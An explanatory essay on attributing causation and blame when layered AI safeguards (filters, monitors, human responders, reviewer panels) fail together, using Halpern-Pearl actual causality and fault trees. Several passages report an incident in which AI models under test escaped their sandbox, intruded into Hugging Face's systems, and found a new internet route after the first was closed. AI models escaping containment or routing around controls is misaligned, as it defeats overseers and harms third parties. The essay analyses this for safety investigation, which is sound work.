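# Assigning blame when several AI safeguards fail together: actual causation, degrees of responsibility and the Shapley value

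## How safeguards fail together, and how a causal model represents it

A safeguard is a component meant to stop an AI system from carrying out a harmful action. It may be a filter that blocks certain outputs, a monitor that tracks what the system does, a human reviewer, or a computing environment with no outside connection. Developers usually install several because they do not fully trust any one of them, a practice engineers call defence in depth. The standard picture of it is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and an accident happens when the holes line up.

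The case for stacking protections rests on multiplying their failure probabilities. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare a single technique that fails 1 time in 100 with ten techniques that each fail 1 time in 10. If the ten fail independently, and harm requires all of them to fail, harm gets through 1 time in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, harm gets through 1 time in 10, the same as with only one of the ten techniques.

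That arithmetic applies before a harm occurs. After a harm, several protections have usually failed, and investigators want to know which of the failures caused it. In July 2026, for instance, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes protections that the company used in its public products but not in this test, monitors that were not running, an isolated environment with unknown flaws, and early warnings that staff did not escalate properly. Each of these looks like a cause. The natural test is to ask, for each failure, whether the harm would have happened without it. This test is useful, but under some arrangements of safeguards the answer is yes for every failure, so the test identifies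 no cause. To see when this happens, an investigator has to write down exactly how the safeguards work together.

### Causes in general and the cause of one event

Philosophers distinguish claims about general tendencies (type causality) from claims about particular events (actual causality). *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) contrasts the type claim "smoking causes cancer" with the actual claim that David's thirty years of heavy smoking caused him to get cancer last year. For safeguards, a type claim might be that too many false alarms cause responders to miss real ones. An actual claim might be that a particular leak happened because a responder missed the alarm at 2:14 on Tuesday morning.

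A general causal claim doesn't establish what caused a particular failure. Overloaded responders may well miss alarms, but if no alarm sounded on Tuesday, that tendency played no part in Tuesday's failure. *Responsibility of AI Systems* (Dastani and Yazdanpanah, 2022) describes different uses for type causality, which concerns general claims, and actual causality, which concerns particular events. People who build predictive models from data use type causality to check whether a decision rests on an accidental correlation. Actual causality is for tracing a specific outcome back to the system, or the part of a system, that has to account for it. An inquiry into a joint failure is therefore about actual causality.

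These methods may seem circular, because they look for causes using models that already contain causal relationships. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, reply that they do not aim to reduce causation to something else. They combine general knowledge in the model, such as that lightning can start forest fires, with the facts of one occasion to work out what caused the fire of June 10, 2000.

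A filter that fails to block something has, in a sense, done nothing, and it is not obvious that doing nothing can cause anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) gives the example of Anna, whose failure to water her plant may cause it to die, and contrasts this with the philosopher David Armstrong's view that omissions are "not part of the real driving force in nature". On Armstrong's view, when safeguards fail, only the AI system causes the harm. One reply is that causes are facts, and it is a fact that Anna did not water the plant. Another, from the legal theorists Hart and Honoré, is that "he did not pull the signal" describes what the man did, though by way of contrast. The models described below avoid the dispute. They treat a cause as a variable having a certain value, and "the filter failed" is as much a value as "the filter worked".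 This may not satisfy a metaphysician, but an inquiry into safeguards seems to need it, because a safeguard's only purpose is to stop things.

### Structural causal models, interventions and the but-for test

A structural causal model consists of variables and of equations that fix how each variable depends on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill:

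- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the meat's doneness from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). The connection, the igniter and the presence of meat are each 1 or 0. With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the gas level and the flame are both 3, and the meat comes out well done.

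A model's exogenous variables, such as the knob setting, are taken as given, and its equations determine the endogenous variables. A context is a full setting of the exogenous variables. If no variable depends on itself through other variables, the context fixes the values of all the endogenous variables, which can be worked out one equation at a time.

The equals sign here is closer to assignment in a programming language than to equality in algebra, because the equation makes flame depend on gas level but not the reverse. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing its equation and leaving all the others alone. This makes sense because, as Halpern and Pearl put it, each equation stands for a distinct mechanism. Suppose someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it so that the flame is low. The modeller replaces the second equation with Flame = 1 and recomputes.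 The meat is now rare, but the gas level is still 3, because changing the flame affects the meat and not the gas.

An event is a but-for cause of an outcome if both happened and the outcome would not have happened without the event. Courts use this test, and interventions let us state it formally. Halpern writes [X ← x′]¬φ for "after setting X to x′, φ does not hold". Then X = x is a but-for cause of φ if X = x and φ are both true and [X ← x′]¬φ holds for some other value x′. Pressing the igniter was a but-for cause of the meat being cooked, because the meat stays raw if Igniter is set to 0.

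### A filter, a monitor and a responder

Take an AI agent, a system that acts on a computer by itself, working inside a company. It attempts something harmful, say sending a file of customer records to an outside address. A filter on outgoing traffic should block the message. Behind the filter stands a second layer with two parts: a monitor that should raise an alarm, and a human responder who should then stop the action before it completes. Let F, M and R stand for the filter, the monitor and the responder, with 1 meaning "failed" and 0 meaning "worked", and let H be 1 if the harm occurs. Then

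H = F AND (M OR R).

The AND is there because the agent has to get past both layers, and the OR is there because the monitoring layer fails if either the alarm or the response fails. Real arrangements are similar. Since the July incident, OpenAI has had automated monitors page its staff, and for the most severe alerts it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. One part can fail while the other works. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' activity on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion into Hugging Face, but the on-call staff who investigated it advised that the run did not need to stop. In the notation above, M = 0 and R = 1.

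Now suppose that all three failed. The filter did not recognise the file, the monitor raised no alarm, and the responder's pager was switched off. Since there was no alarm to respond to, R = 1 here means that the responder would not have stopped the action even if the monitor had worked. Whether the responder's defect, which was never tested, should count as much as the monitor's depends on the order of events inside the layer, which this equation leaves out. To apply the but-for test, we change one entry at a time and recompute H.

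| What is set to "worked" | F | M | R | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (what happened) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| filter | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| monitor | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| responder | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| monitor and responder | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The filter's failure is a but-for cause of the leak. The monitor's failure is not, because a working monitor would have sent its alarm to a dead pager. The responder's failure is not either, because a responder with a working pager would have received no alarm. Yet the last row shows that the monitoring layer would have prevented the leak if all of it had worked. The monitor's supplier and the responder's manager can each truthfully say that fixing their part alone would not have prevented the leak, and an investigator who has only the but-for test must attribute the entire leak to the filter. That seems wrong, because most people would want to count the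 monitoring layer's failure among the causes, and it is odd if a layer can cause something that no part of it helped cause.

### Which arrangements make the trouble

It is tempting to blame redundancy. With so many safeguards in place, the thought runs, no single failure can matter, since there was always another safeguard to catch the problem. But the others did not catch it. Consider n layers, any one of which would have been enough to stop the harm:

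H = L1 AND L2 AND … AND Ln.

If every layer fails, setting any one failure to 0 makes H equal to 0, so each failure is a but-for cause, however many layers there are. Halpern's version of the case is a forest fire that needs both a lightning strike and an arsonist's match. Each is a but-for cause of the fire, and an effect can have any number of them. Before the event, each layer is redundant as long as another one works. Afterwards, the investigator holds the other failures fixed, and given those failures, any one layer would have prevented the harm if it had worked.

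Correlation between the layers does not alter this verdict, although it greatly changes the probability of harm. In Dung and Mai's example, harm is a billion times more likely when failures are perfectly correlated than when they are independent. But an intervention repairs one layer and leaves the rest as they were, so if all ten have failed, each failure is still a but-for cause. A defect that lies behind several failures is another candidate cause if the modeller gives it its own variable. Redundancy does create a puzzle when safeguards succeed. If two layers would each have stopped an attack and both worked, neither was a but-for cause of the attack's failure, so it is unclear how to divide the credit.

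For harm, the trouble starts when more has gone wrong than the harm required. The simplest case is one layer with two defects, either of which disables it:

H = D1 OR D2.

If both defects are present, neither is a but-for cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Halpern's forest fire is overdetermined when the lightning and the match would each have been enough to burn the forest down. Halpern uses a pair of arsonists in *Actual Causality* to show that the diagram of what influences what is the same whether both causes are needed (the AND case) or either is enough (the OR case), since two arrows run into the fire in both. So even an accurate diagram of a company's safeguards cannot settle a question of cause without the equation for how the defects combine.

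Panels that decide by vote fall in between. Suppose three reviewers look at each risky action, the action goes ahead if at least two approve it, and V1, V2 and V3 record wrongful approvals:

H = 1 if V1 + V2 + V3 ≥ 2, and otherwise 0.

If exactly two of the three reviewers approve wrongly, each approval is a but-for cause. If all three do, none is, so, strangely, the third mistake stops the other two from being but-for causes. In Halpern's example of an election with eleven voters, each vote for the winner is decisive at 6–5, but no vote is at 11–0. In general, when harm requires k of n possible failures, each failure is a but-for cause if exactly k occur, and none is if more than k occur. For independent layers, k = n, so there can never be more than k failures. For a single layer with many defects, k = 1, so if two or more defects occur, none is a but-for cause.

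The last arrangement has several routes to the same harm. Perhaps the agent can send the file by email, where a content filter E and a check on the recipient G both stand in the way, or else upload it to a public website, where there is only an upload filter U:

H = (E AND G) OR U.

The form comes from an example that Halpern discusses, in which a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and fires his own gun. If all three safeguards are defective, repairing any one leaves a route open, so there is again no but-for cause. If the recipient check was sound, the upload filter's failure is a but-for cause and the email filter's is not. The OR belongs in the equation only if the agent would have tried the second route on finding the first one shut. That depends on the agent, but it is often a safe assumption with recent systems. According to OpenAI's report, engineers closed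 the path the agents had been using to reach the internet, and within days the agents had found another through the same software. OpenAI also calls for controls that are "multiple, overlapping, and independent", and warns that a supporting service can become an alternative route around them. Forgetting such a route means writing an AND where the equation needs an OR.

We can find the but-for causes in any arrangement by listing the smallest combinations of the actual failures that would have been enough for the harm, which reliability engineers call minimal cut sets. The but-for causes are the failures that appear in every combination. In the running example, the combinations are {F, M} and {F, R}, and only F appears in both. With independent layers, there is a single combination containing every failure, so every failure is a but-for cause. With two defects in one layer, or an upload route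 beside an email route, the combinations share no failure, so there are no but-for causes.

### Three questions to keep apart

The running example also shows how easily an inquiry can confuse different questions. One is whether a given failure was a cause of the harm at all. This is a yes-or-no question, and the but-for test seems to give the wrong answer for M and R.

A second question is how much of the harm belongs to each failure. Causation is all or nothing, but, as Halpern remarks, "not all causes are equal": a vote in an 11–0 win seems to carry less responsibility for the result than a vote in a 6–5 win. Two people could agree that the filter, the monitor and the responder all contributed to the leak and still disagree about how much of the harm belongs to each.

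The leak is only part of the evidence for deciding what to repair. Suppose that the filter fails on 1 attempt in 100 and that the monitor and the responder each fail on 1 in 10, all independently. Harm then gets through on 19 attempts in 10,000. A monitor that never failed would reduce this to 10. Halving the filter's failure rate would reduce it by about as much, to 9.5. So a company might sensibly spend its money on improving the monitor, even though a working monitor would have made no difference on the night of the leak.

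## The Halpern-Pearl test and failures that were each enough

In the running example, the but-for test does not count the monitor's failure as a cause of the leak, because the test changes only what the monitor did and leaves the pager off. If the pager had been on, the leak would have depended entirely on whether the monitor raised its alarm. Halpern and Pearl's definition of actual cause allows for such cases. An event can be a cause even if the outcome did not depend on it in the actual circumstances, as long as the outcome depends on it under some contingency, meaning with certain other variables set to chosen values.

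It is difficult to say which contingencies should count, because an investigator who could change anything else about the situation could make almost any event look decisive. Halpern and Pearl set a limit in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern revised it again in 2015. Under all three versions, the filter's failure caused the leak, but the versions give different results for the monitor and the responder.

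### Three conditions

Take a model and a context, which together fix what happened. Let X be one or more endogenous variables, x their actual values, and φ the outcome. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: X = x and φ are both true.
- AC2: There is a set W of other endogenous variables, a permitted setting w of those variables, and an alternative setting x′ of X, such that [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ.
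- AC3: No smaller set of variables taken from X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

In words, the events happened, the outcome depends on the candidate under some permitted contingency, and no smaller set will do.

AC1 rules out events that never occurred, so a monitor that worked cannot have caused the leak by failing. AC3 excludes irrelevant details from a cause. Halpern points out that without it, if a dropped cigarette caused a fire, then so did the dropped cigarette together with a sneeze. AC2 is the hard part, and the three versions of the definition differ only in what they permit under AC2.

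X may contain several variables, so a cause can be a combination, such as "the monitor failed and the responder failed". Each variable in X must be endogenous, so F, M and R are endogenous in the running example. The context sets them to 1, and an intervention can override those values.

Halpern proves that every but-for cause is an actual cause on all three versions, because W can be empty. The filter's failure is therefore an actual cause, since setting F to 0 and changing nothing else makes H 0. Testing M and R requires a contingency.

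### Contingencies that never happened

On the original version, from 2001, an investigator may set the variables in W to any values, including values they never had. For the monitor, the obvious contingency is a working responder, so W = {R} and R is set to 0:

- with M = 0, H = 1 AND (0 OR 0) = 0
- with M = 1, H = 1 AND (1 OR 0) = 1

Under this contingency, the leak happens if and only if the monitor fails, so M = 1 is a cause. By the same argument with the roles swapped, R = 1 is also a cause.

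AC2 as stated above needs only the first of those two lines, and that would be too lax. Suppose that the office coffee machine was broken that night and that the modeller, for some reason, gave it a variable. Choose the contingency in which the filter worked. With F set to 0 and the coffee machine mended, there is no leak, so AC2 holds and the broken coffee machine caused the leak. To prevent this, the 2001 version adds a sufficiency clause. It divides the endogenous variables into W and the rest, Z, where Z includes X. Writing z* for the values that the variables in Z actually had, it requires that

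[X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z*]φ for every subset Z′ of Z.

When we return the candidate to its actual value, the outcome must occur despite the contingency, and it must still occur if we also return any of the variables in Z to their actual values. The coffee machine fails this requirement because there is still no leak when the machine is broken and the filter works. The monitor passes, as the second line of the calculation shows. Returning variables in Z to their actual values changes nothing in the running example, but it matters most when one failure preempts another.

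The clause was still too weak. Hopkins and Pearl showed this with the prisoner and the two guns. In their story A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C kills the prisoner with a gun of his own. The file with two ways out has the same form,

H = (E AND G) OR U,

where E is the email content filter's failure, G the recipient check's and U the upload filter's. Suppose that the email filter was defective, the recipient check was sound, and the file left through the defective upload filter. So E = 1, G = 0 and U = 1. Nobody would say that the email filter caused this leak, because the recipient check had closed that route. On the 2001 version it did. Let W = {G, U}, and set G to 1 and U to 0. Now the file gets out if E = 1 and stays in if E = 0, and the sufficiency clause holds.

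The trouble with this contingency is that it opens one route while closing the other. The updated version, which Halpern and Pearl published in a journal in 2005, therefore requires the outcome to survive every part of the contingency as well as the whole:

[X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z*]φ for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z.

If we apply only the part that closes the upload route, setting U to 0 and leaving G alone, the file stays inside even with E = 1, because the recipient check is sound. The condition fails, so the email filter is not a cause. The correction does not change the result for the monitor. The monitor's contingency changes only R, and with M = 1 the leak happens whether or not R changes. So the filter, the monitor and the responder are three separate causes of the leak under both the 2001 and the 2005 versions.

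### Holding things as they were

Critics later found that the 2005 version allowed contingencies that led to strange verdicts. In Weslake's example, a lamp has three switches, each of which can be set to −1, 0 or 1, and it lights if at least two are in the same position. One switch is at 1 and the other two are at −1, so the lamp is on. The switch at 1 seems to have nothing to do with this, but the 2005 version counts its position as a cause of the light, because the lamp would have depended on it if one of the other two had been at 1.

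Livengood found a similar problem in elections. If a candidate wins by 17 votes to 2, only the 17 votes are causes of the victory. If a third candidate stands and receives no votes, the two votes for the loser become causes of the victory too. This is because if eight of the winner's supporters switched to the third candidate, the count would be 9–2–8, and the election would be tied if one of the loser's two supporters also switched to the third candidate.

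One can repair these verdicts by adding variables to the model, or by ranking contingencies according to how normal they are, but Halpern did not find such repairs always satisfactory. The modified version of 2015 restricts the contingencies instead. An investigator may hold other variables at the values they actually had, and may not set them to anything else. Writing w* for the actual values of W, AC2 becomes

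[X ← x′, W ← w*]¬φ for some W and some x′.

The sufficiency clause is now redundant, because φ must occur when X and W have their actual values. The odd switch is correctly ruled out as a cause of the lamp being lit, since the lamp stays lit whatever that switch does while the other two are at −1. The defective email filter is also correctly ruled out as a cause of the leak. With the recipient check working and the upload filter broken, the leak does not depend on E, whichever variables are held fixed.

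In the running example, setting the monitor's variable M to 0 leaves H at 1 whether an investigator holds R at 1, F at 1, both or neither, so M = 1 is not a cause. The same reasoning rules out R = 1. But setting M and R to 0 together makes H equal to 0, and since neither change is enough alone, the pair satisfies AC3. The pair {F, M} does not, because changing F alone would have been enough. The causes of the leak on the 2015 version are therefore {F} and {M, R}. Halpern calls each member of a set like {M, R} part of a cause.

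| Failure | But-for test | 2001 and 2005 versions | 2015 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter (F) | cause | cause | cause |
| Monitor (M) | not a cause | cause | part of the cause {M, R} |
| Responder (R) | not a cause | cause | part of the cause {M, R} |

The 2015 version is the strictest of the three. Halpern proves that anything that is part of a cause under this version is a cause under both earlier ones. The reverse doesn't always hold, as the lamp example shows.

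Another of Halpern's examples shows what the stricter rule changes when contributions come in amounts. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it took 120 kilograms to kill them, each company's dumping is a but-for cause. If 50 was enough, the companies are like the monitor and the responder. Each is a cause on the earlier versions, and the two together are one joint cause on the 2015 version. If 80 was enough, A is a but-for cause, and on the 2015 version B is not even part of a cause. On the earlier versions, B's status depends on how much A could have dumped. If A's only options were 0 and 100 kilograms, B is not a cause. If A could have dumped 50, B is a cause, because B's share would then have been decisive. It seems odd that B's causal role should depend on an amount that A never dumped. However, Halpern notes that B would typically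 be considered a contributing cause in law, and suggests that a measure of blame may handle the case better than any verdict on causation.

### Causes as minimal repairs

The sets {F} and {M, R} are also the minimal sets of failures whose joint repair would have prevented the leak. The filter, the monitor and the responder do not depend on one another in the model, so changing one leaves the others as they were, whether or not we hold them fixed. AC2 therefore amounts to setting the variables in X to "worked" and checking whether the harm goes away, and AC3 keeps the minimal sets for which it does. In a model where harm depends directly on the components, the 2015 version is the but-for test applied to groups.

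Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, prove this for fault trees, a large class of models. Reliability engineers use these diagrams to trace a system's failure through AND and OR gates to the failures of single components. The equation H = F AND (M OR R) is a small fault tree. The theorem holds even if the modeller gives the intermediate gates their own variables, such as L = M OR R for the failure of the whole monitoring layer, because a fault tree contains no NOT. Repairing a component can never make a gate fail, so a working gate would keep working without being held fixed, and holding a failed gate at "failed" can only keep the harm in place. Which sets of components count as causes therefore depends only on which combinations of failures produce the harm, however the engineer draws the tree.

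These repair sets differ from the minimal cut sets, which for the leak are {F, M} and {F, R}. A repair has to break both cut sets, either by fixing the filter alone or by fixing the monitor and the responder together. *From Checking to Inference* (2020), which uses the 2015 version, similarly distinguishes actual causes from the sufficient causes that fault tree analysis produces.

Caltais and colleagues also give a method for getting from one to the other. They delete the components that worked, swap the ANDs and ORs, and find the minimal cut sets of the result. The leak's equation becomes F OR (M AND R), whose minimal cut sets are {F} and {M, R}.

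If all three safeguards on the file with two ways out are defective, the cut sets are {E, G} and {U}, and there is no but-for cause. On the 2001 and 2005 versions, each of the three defects is a cause. On the 2015 version, the causes are {E, U} and {G, U}, because keeping the file inside required fixing the upload filter and one of the two email checks. The upload filter appears in both sets, which shows that no repair would have worked without fixing it. The list of three separate causes from the earlier versions does not show this.

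In many models, the versions differ only in how they group components into causes. Caltais and colleagues show that under the 2001 and 2005 versions, every component in a cut set that actually occurred is a cause. If each part of the tree feeds into only one gate, no other component is a cause. A component belongs to one of those cut sets exactly when it belongs to one of the minimal repair sets. So for trees of this kind, an investigator who lists every component that is a cause, or part of one, gets the same list under all three versions.

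In other cases, the verdict of the earlier versions can depend on how someone draws the tree, as Caltais and colleagues show with the "fish doorbell" in Utrecht. A canal lock there stays shut to migrating fish if the electricity fails or if no one raises an alert, which requires lapses by both the public watching an underwater camera and the lock operator. Suppose the power is off and the public misses the fish, but the operator is watching. On the 2001 version, the public's lapse is a cause of the lock's staying shut if the model has no variable for "no one raised an alert". If the modeller adds that variable, the lapse is no longer a cause, although the logic is the same. They regard this sensitivity as a merit, because a gate in the middle of the tree stands for a real event that could happen in a way the model left out. An investigator who wants the same verdict from two equivalent diagrams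 has a reason to prefer the 2015 version.

Researchers on automated diagnosis have defined similar sets in a different way. Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, considers a circuit in which an AND gate feeds an OR gate. The OR gate's other input is 1, so the circuit should output 1, but it outputs 0. A diagnosis is a set of components such that assuming they are faulty makes the observation consistent with the model. Here the minimal diagnosis is the OR gate alone, since a fault in the AND gate could not explain the output.

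Bertossi then shows that a component is an actual cause, given a minimal set of changes to other components, exactly when the component and those others together form a minimal diagnosis. Bertossi's contingencies are changes, as in the 2001 and 2005 definitions, so the result connects the two ways of speaking. In the leak, calling the monitor a cause under the contingency that the responder worked means that repairing both would have been enough to prevent the leak, but repairing only one would not. *From Causes for Database Queries to Repairs and Model-Based Diagnosis and Back* (2015) finds the same correspondence in databases, where repairing means deleting records until the data obey a rule.

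### A panel in which everyone was wrong

The panel of three reviewers needs two objections to block a risky action. Suppose none objects, so V1, V2 and V3 are all 1, and the action does harm. Any one reviewer can point out that the action would still have gone ahead if they alone had objected, because two approvals were enough.

Each approval is a cause under the 2001 and 2005 versions. For V1, the relevant contingency is that the second reviewer objected. If the first reviewer then approves, there are two approvals and the action goes ahead. If the first reviewer objects, there is only one and the action does not go ahead. Adding a vote counter to the model, like the one Halpern and Pearl discuss for an election where either of two votes is enough, does not change this result. The count is lower under the contingency than it actually was, but the sufficiency clause requires only the outcome,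 not the intermediate variables, to stay the same.

Under the 2015 version of the test, each pair of approvals ({V1, V2}, {V1, V3} and {V2, V3}) is a cause, but no single approval is, because the panel would have blocked the action only if at least two reviewers had objected. Each approval is therefore part of a cause, and the test treats all three reviewers equally, which seems right for three people who made the same mistake.

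In this example, the pairs of approvals that would have blocked the action if changed are the same as the pairs that were enough to let it through. This is true whenever an odd-sized panel decides by simple majority and every member is wrong, but the two kinds of set can differ in other cases. Suppose there are four reviewers, two approvals are still enough, and all four approve. The cut sets are still pairs, but blocking the action now takes three changed votes, so the causes are sets of three. In general, if m reviewers approve wrongly and k approvals were enough, the causes are the sets of m − k + 1 approvals.

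This formula avoids an apparent paradox of the but-for test, under which a third mistaken approval stopped the first two from being causes. With two wrongful approvals, m − k + 1 is 1, so each is a cause by itself. With three, it is 2, so each pair of approvals is a cause. The extra mistake means that two approvals would have had to change to prevent the failure, instead of one, but every approval is still part of a cause. The list of causes gets long when panels are large. In an 11–0 election where six votes were enough, each of the 462 possible sets of six votes is a cause of the victory.

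### Whether "part of a cause" answers the question

Under the 2001 and 2005 versions of the test, the monitor's failure caused the leak. Under the 2015 version, it was part of a cause but not a cause itself. In lecture slides surveying the subject, Halpern admits that this kind of verdict "seems inconsistent with natural language usage" and offers two ways to think about it.

One reading is that what people ordinarily call a cause is, under the definition, part of a cause. The other is that the disjunction is the cause. "The monitor or the responder failed" is a but-for cause of the leak, because the leak would not have happened if neither had failed. This second reading is quite natural for safeguards, since the disjunction describes the failure of the monitoring layer. It also removes the worry that a layer might cause a leak to which none of its parts contributed, because the layer's failure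 is a but-for cause and the two defects that each disabled it are the parts of a joint cause.

The best argument for the 2015 verdict is that it distinguishes harm that needed both failures from harm that either failure was enough to cause. The earlier versions call both failures causes in either situation, and Halpern counts this difference in favour of the 2015 version. If the harm needed both failures, repairing one would have prevented it, but if either was enough, preventing it required repairing both. A company told only that its monitor caused the leak may buy a better monitor and wrongly believe that it would have kept the file inside that night, when the file would still have leaked because the pager was dead.

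However, the monitor's supplier can now say that, under the leading formal definition of causation, its product did not cause the leak. That would be a correct report of the definition, but it would mislead almost everyone who read it. The technical literature also uses the word "cause" inconsistently. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) says that if two arsonists each drop a match and one match was enough, each is an actual cause of the fire. The 2001 and 2005 versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition give this result, but the 2015 version does not.

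*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) adopts the 2015 version, but also lists later work by Beckers that defines a cause as a necessary element of a set of events sufficient for the outcome. By that definition the monitor is a cause without qualification, since {F, M} was enough for the leak and {F} was not. Whether the leak was overdetermined also depends on the definition of causation. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) defines overdetermination as occurring when something is a cause under a theory but fails the but-for test. The leak is then overdetermined under the 2005 version, where M is a cause, but not under the 2015 version, where the pair {M, R} passes the but-for test as a whole.

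These are mostly objections to a word. An investigator can answer them by writing the finding out in full, so that the supplier can't quote it as an acquittal: the monitor's failure was one of two defects that each disabled the monitoring layer, and the leak would have been prevented only if the filter had worked or both defects had been repaired.

Another objection is that the test counts too much as a cause. In an example that Halpern takes from Hitchcock, a bodyguard puts an antidote into a victim's coffee, but the assassin has had a change of heart and never adds the poison. The antidote is a cause of the victim's survival on the 2005 version, and part of a cause, together with the assassin's restraint, on the 2015 version. Similarly, suppose an agent never tries to send the customer file, and the company's filter works. The file stays inside if the agent does not try or the filter works,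 which has the same form as M OR R. So the working filter is part of the cause of the file staying inside, just as the monitor's defect is part of the cause of the leak. Yet the monitor's defect disabled a layer that the company was relying on, while the filter had nothing to stop. Halpern does not find the verdict on the antidote so unreasonable, and suggests that those who do can appeal to what is normal. The objection matters less for an inquiry into harm, because the failures under investigation are real, but a company that used the same test to credit its safeguards for months without incidents would overstate what they had done.

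A modeller can also turn a part of a cause into a cause. Following a construction in Halpern's paper, add three variables to the running example: A for "only the monitor failed", B for "only the responder failed", and C for "both failed". The equation becomes

H = F AND (A OR B OR C).

The leak still happens under the same conditions. In the actual case, A and B are 0 and C is 1. If we hold B at 0 and set M to 0, then A and C are both 0, so H is 0, and the monitor's failure is a cause by itself on the 2015 version. The result for fault trees does not rule this out, because B, "only the responder failed", contains a NOT. Halpern defends the changed verdict by arguing that someone who includes these variables cares how the harm came about, and that the monitor's failure is part of why it came about through a double failure. This is a fair defence when the route makes a difference, for instance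 if a double failure let more data out. When the route makes no difference, the contingency is hard to take seriously, because it requires "only the responder failed" to be false on a night when the monitor worked and the responder failed.

Rosenberg and Glymour raise a more serious problem in their review of Halpern's book *Actual Causality*. A gang leader orders an obedient gang to join in a murder, and they all shoot the victim at once. Any one shot would have been enough. If the leader had not acted, nobody would have, so on the 2015 version the leader is a but-for cause. The subordinates are not even parts of a cause, because the leader is sufficient without them in any set that includes the leader, and if only the subordinates had held their fire, the leader's shot would still have killed the victim. Rosenberg and Glymour call this "a morally intolerable result".

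Something similar could happen with safeguards. Suppose either of two reviewers can release a blocked action, and the junior reviewer always copies the senior one. The senior wrongly releases an action, and so does the junior. Under the 2015 version, only the senior's decision is a cause. The earlier versions also count the junior's decision, because they allow the contingency in which the senior refused and the junior released the action anyway.

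Rosenberg and Glymour accept the 2015 verdict when the question is mechanical. If one stuck part makes a second part fail, a mechanic should replace the stuck part, and calling it the cause is helpful. Ibrahim, Klesel and colleagues (2020) built a tool that automates the 2015 test and applied it to aircraft accidents and drones. In *Actual Causality Canvas*, they also distinguish between different purposes for looking for causes. To assign liability, they would ask specifically about people and include failures to do an expected job. To prevent a recurrence, they would collect every sufficient cause, including those that did not occur this time.

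A minimal repair set is too narrow for either purpose. Repairing the filter would have prevented the leak, but the company should still switch the pager back on. Correcting the senior reviewer's judgement would have kept the action blocked, but the junior may have been hired precisely to check that judgement.

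## When one failure overtakes another

The monitor's defect and the responder's have the same role in the equation M OR R because it leaves out the order of events. In many monitoring layers, a responder acts only after an alarm. No alarm sounded on the night of the leak, so the responder never had a chance to make a mistake. This looks like preemption, in which one event causes the outcome before another sufficient event can take effect.

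In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's throw was just as accurate and would have shattered the bottle a moment later. Under the but-for test, Suzy's throw is not a cause, since the bottle would have broken without it, yet almost everyone would say that Suzy broke it and Billy did not.

A model with only the two throws and the bottle cannot reproduce that judgement. Its equation is BS = ST OR BT, where ST and BT stand for the throws and BS for the bottle shattering, and swapping Suzy with Billy changes nothing. To argue that one event rather than the other was the cause, Halpern and Pearl conclude, a modeller needs a variable whose value depends on which of them it was. They add SH and BH, for Suzy's rock and Billy's rock actually hitting the bottle:

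- SH = ST
- BH = BT AND NOT SH
- BS = SH OR BH

Both threw, so Suzy's rock hit (SH = 1) and Billy's did not (BH = 0). The 2015 version of the Halpern-Pearl test lets us hold BH at its actual value, 0. If we then set ST to 0 (Suzy doesn't throw), neither rock hits and the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Setting BT to 0 doesn't save the bottle, whatever we hold fixed at its actual value, because Suzy's rock still hits. Billy's throw is not even part of a cause, because Suzy's throw passes the test without it.

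The 2001 and 2005 versions give the same verdicts in a different way. To make Billy's throw decisive, we would choose the contingency in which Suzy does not throw. But the sufficiency clause requires that the bottle still shatter in that contingency when Billy throws and BH is returned to its actual value of 0. The bottle survives, so Billy's throw is not a cause.

### An alarm that never sounded

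The monitoring layer can have the same treatment. To keep the story simple, replace the dead pager with a responder who was on duty but would have approved anything. As before, M = 1 and R = 1. Let D be 1 if the responder actually approved the action:

- D = (NOT M) AND R
- H = F AND (M OR D)

On the night, D was 0, because nobody asked the responder. (A dead pager fits the same equations if D stands for an alarm that went unanswered.)

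| What is changed | F | M | R | D | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (what happened) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| monitor repaired | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| monitor repaired, D held at 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| responder repaired | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| monitor and responder repaired | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The row with D held at 0 shows that the monitor's failure is a cause on the 2015 version. The pair {M, R} is no longer a cause, because M passes the test alone. Nothing makes the leak depend on R while the monitor is silent, so the causes of the leak are now the filter's failure and the monitor's failure, and the responder's defect is not part of any cause. Halpern gets the same result by adding a variable for "a match and no lightning" to the overdetermined forest fire. All three versions then count the lightning as a cause but not the match.

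If we delete D, the two defects become symmetric again. M OR ((NOT M) AND R) is true in exactly the same cases as M OR R, so nobody could discover D by switching the two defects on and off and watching for harm. The Shapley value uses only the results of such combinations, so it treats the monitor and the responder alike in both models. The distinction depends on one intermediate variable, D, and the evidence for its value, such as a log with no alert and no approval in it.

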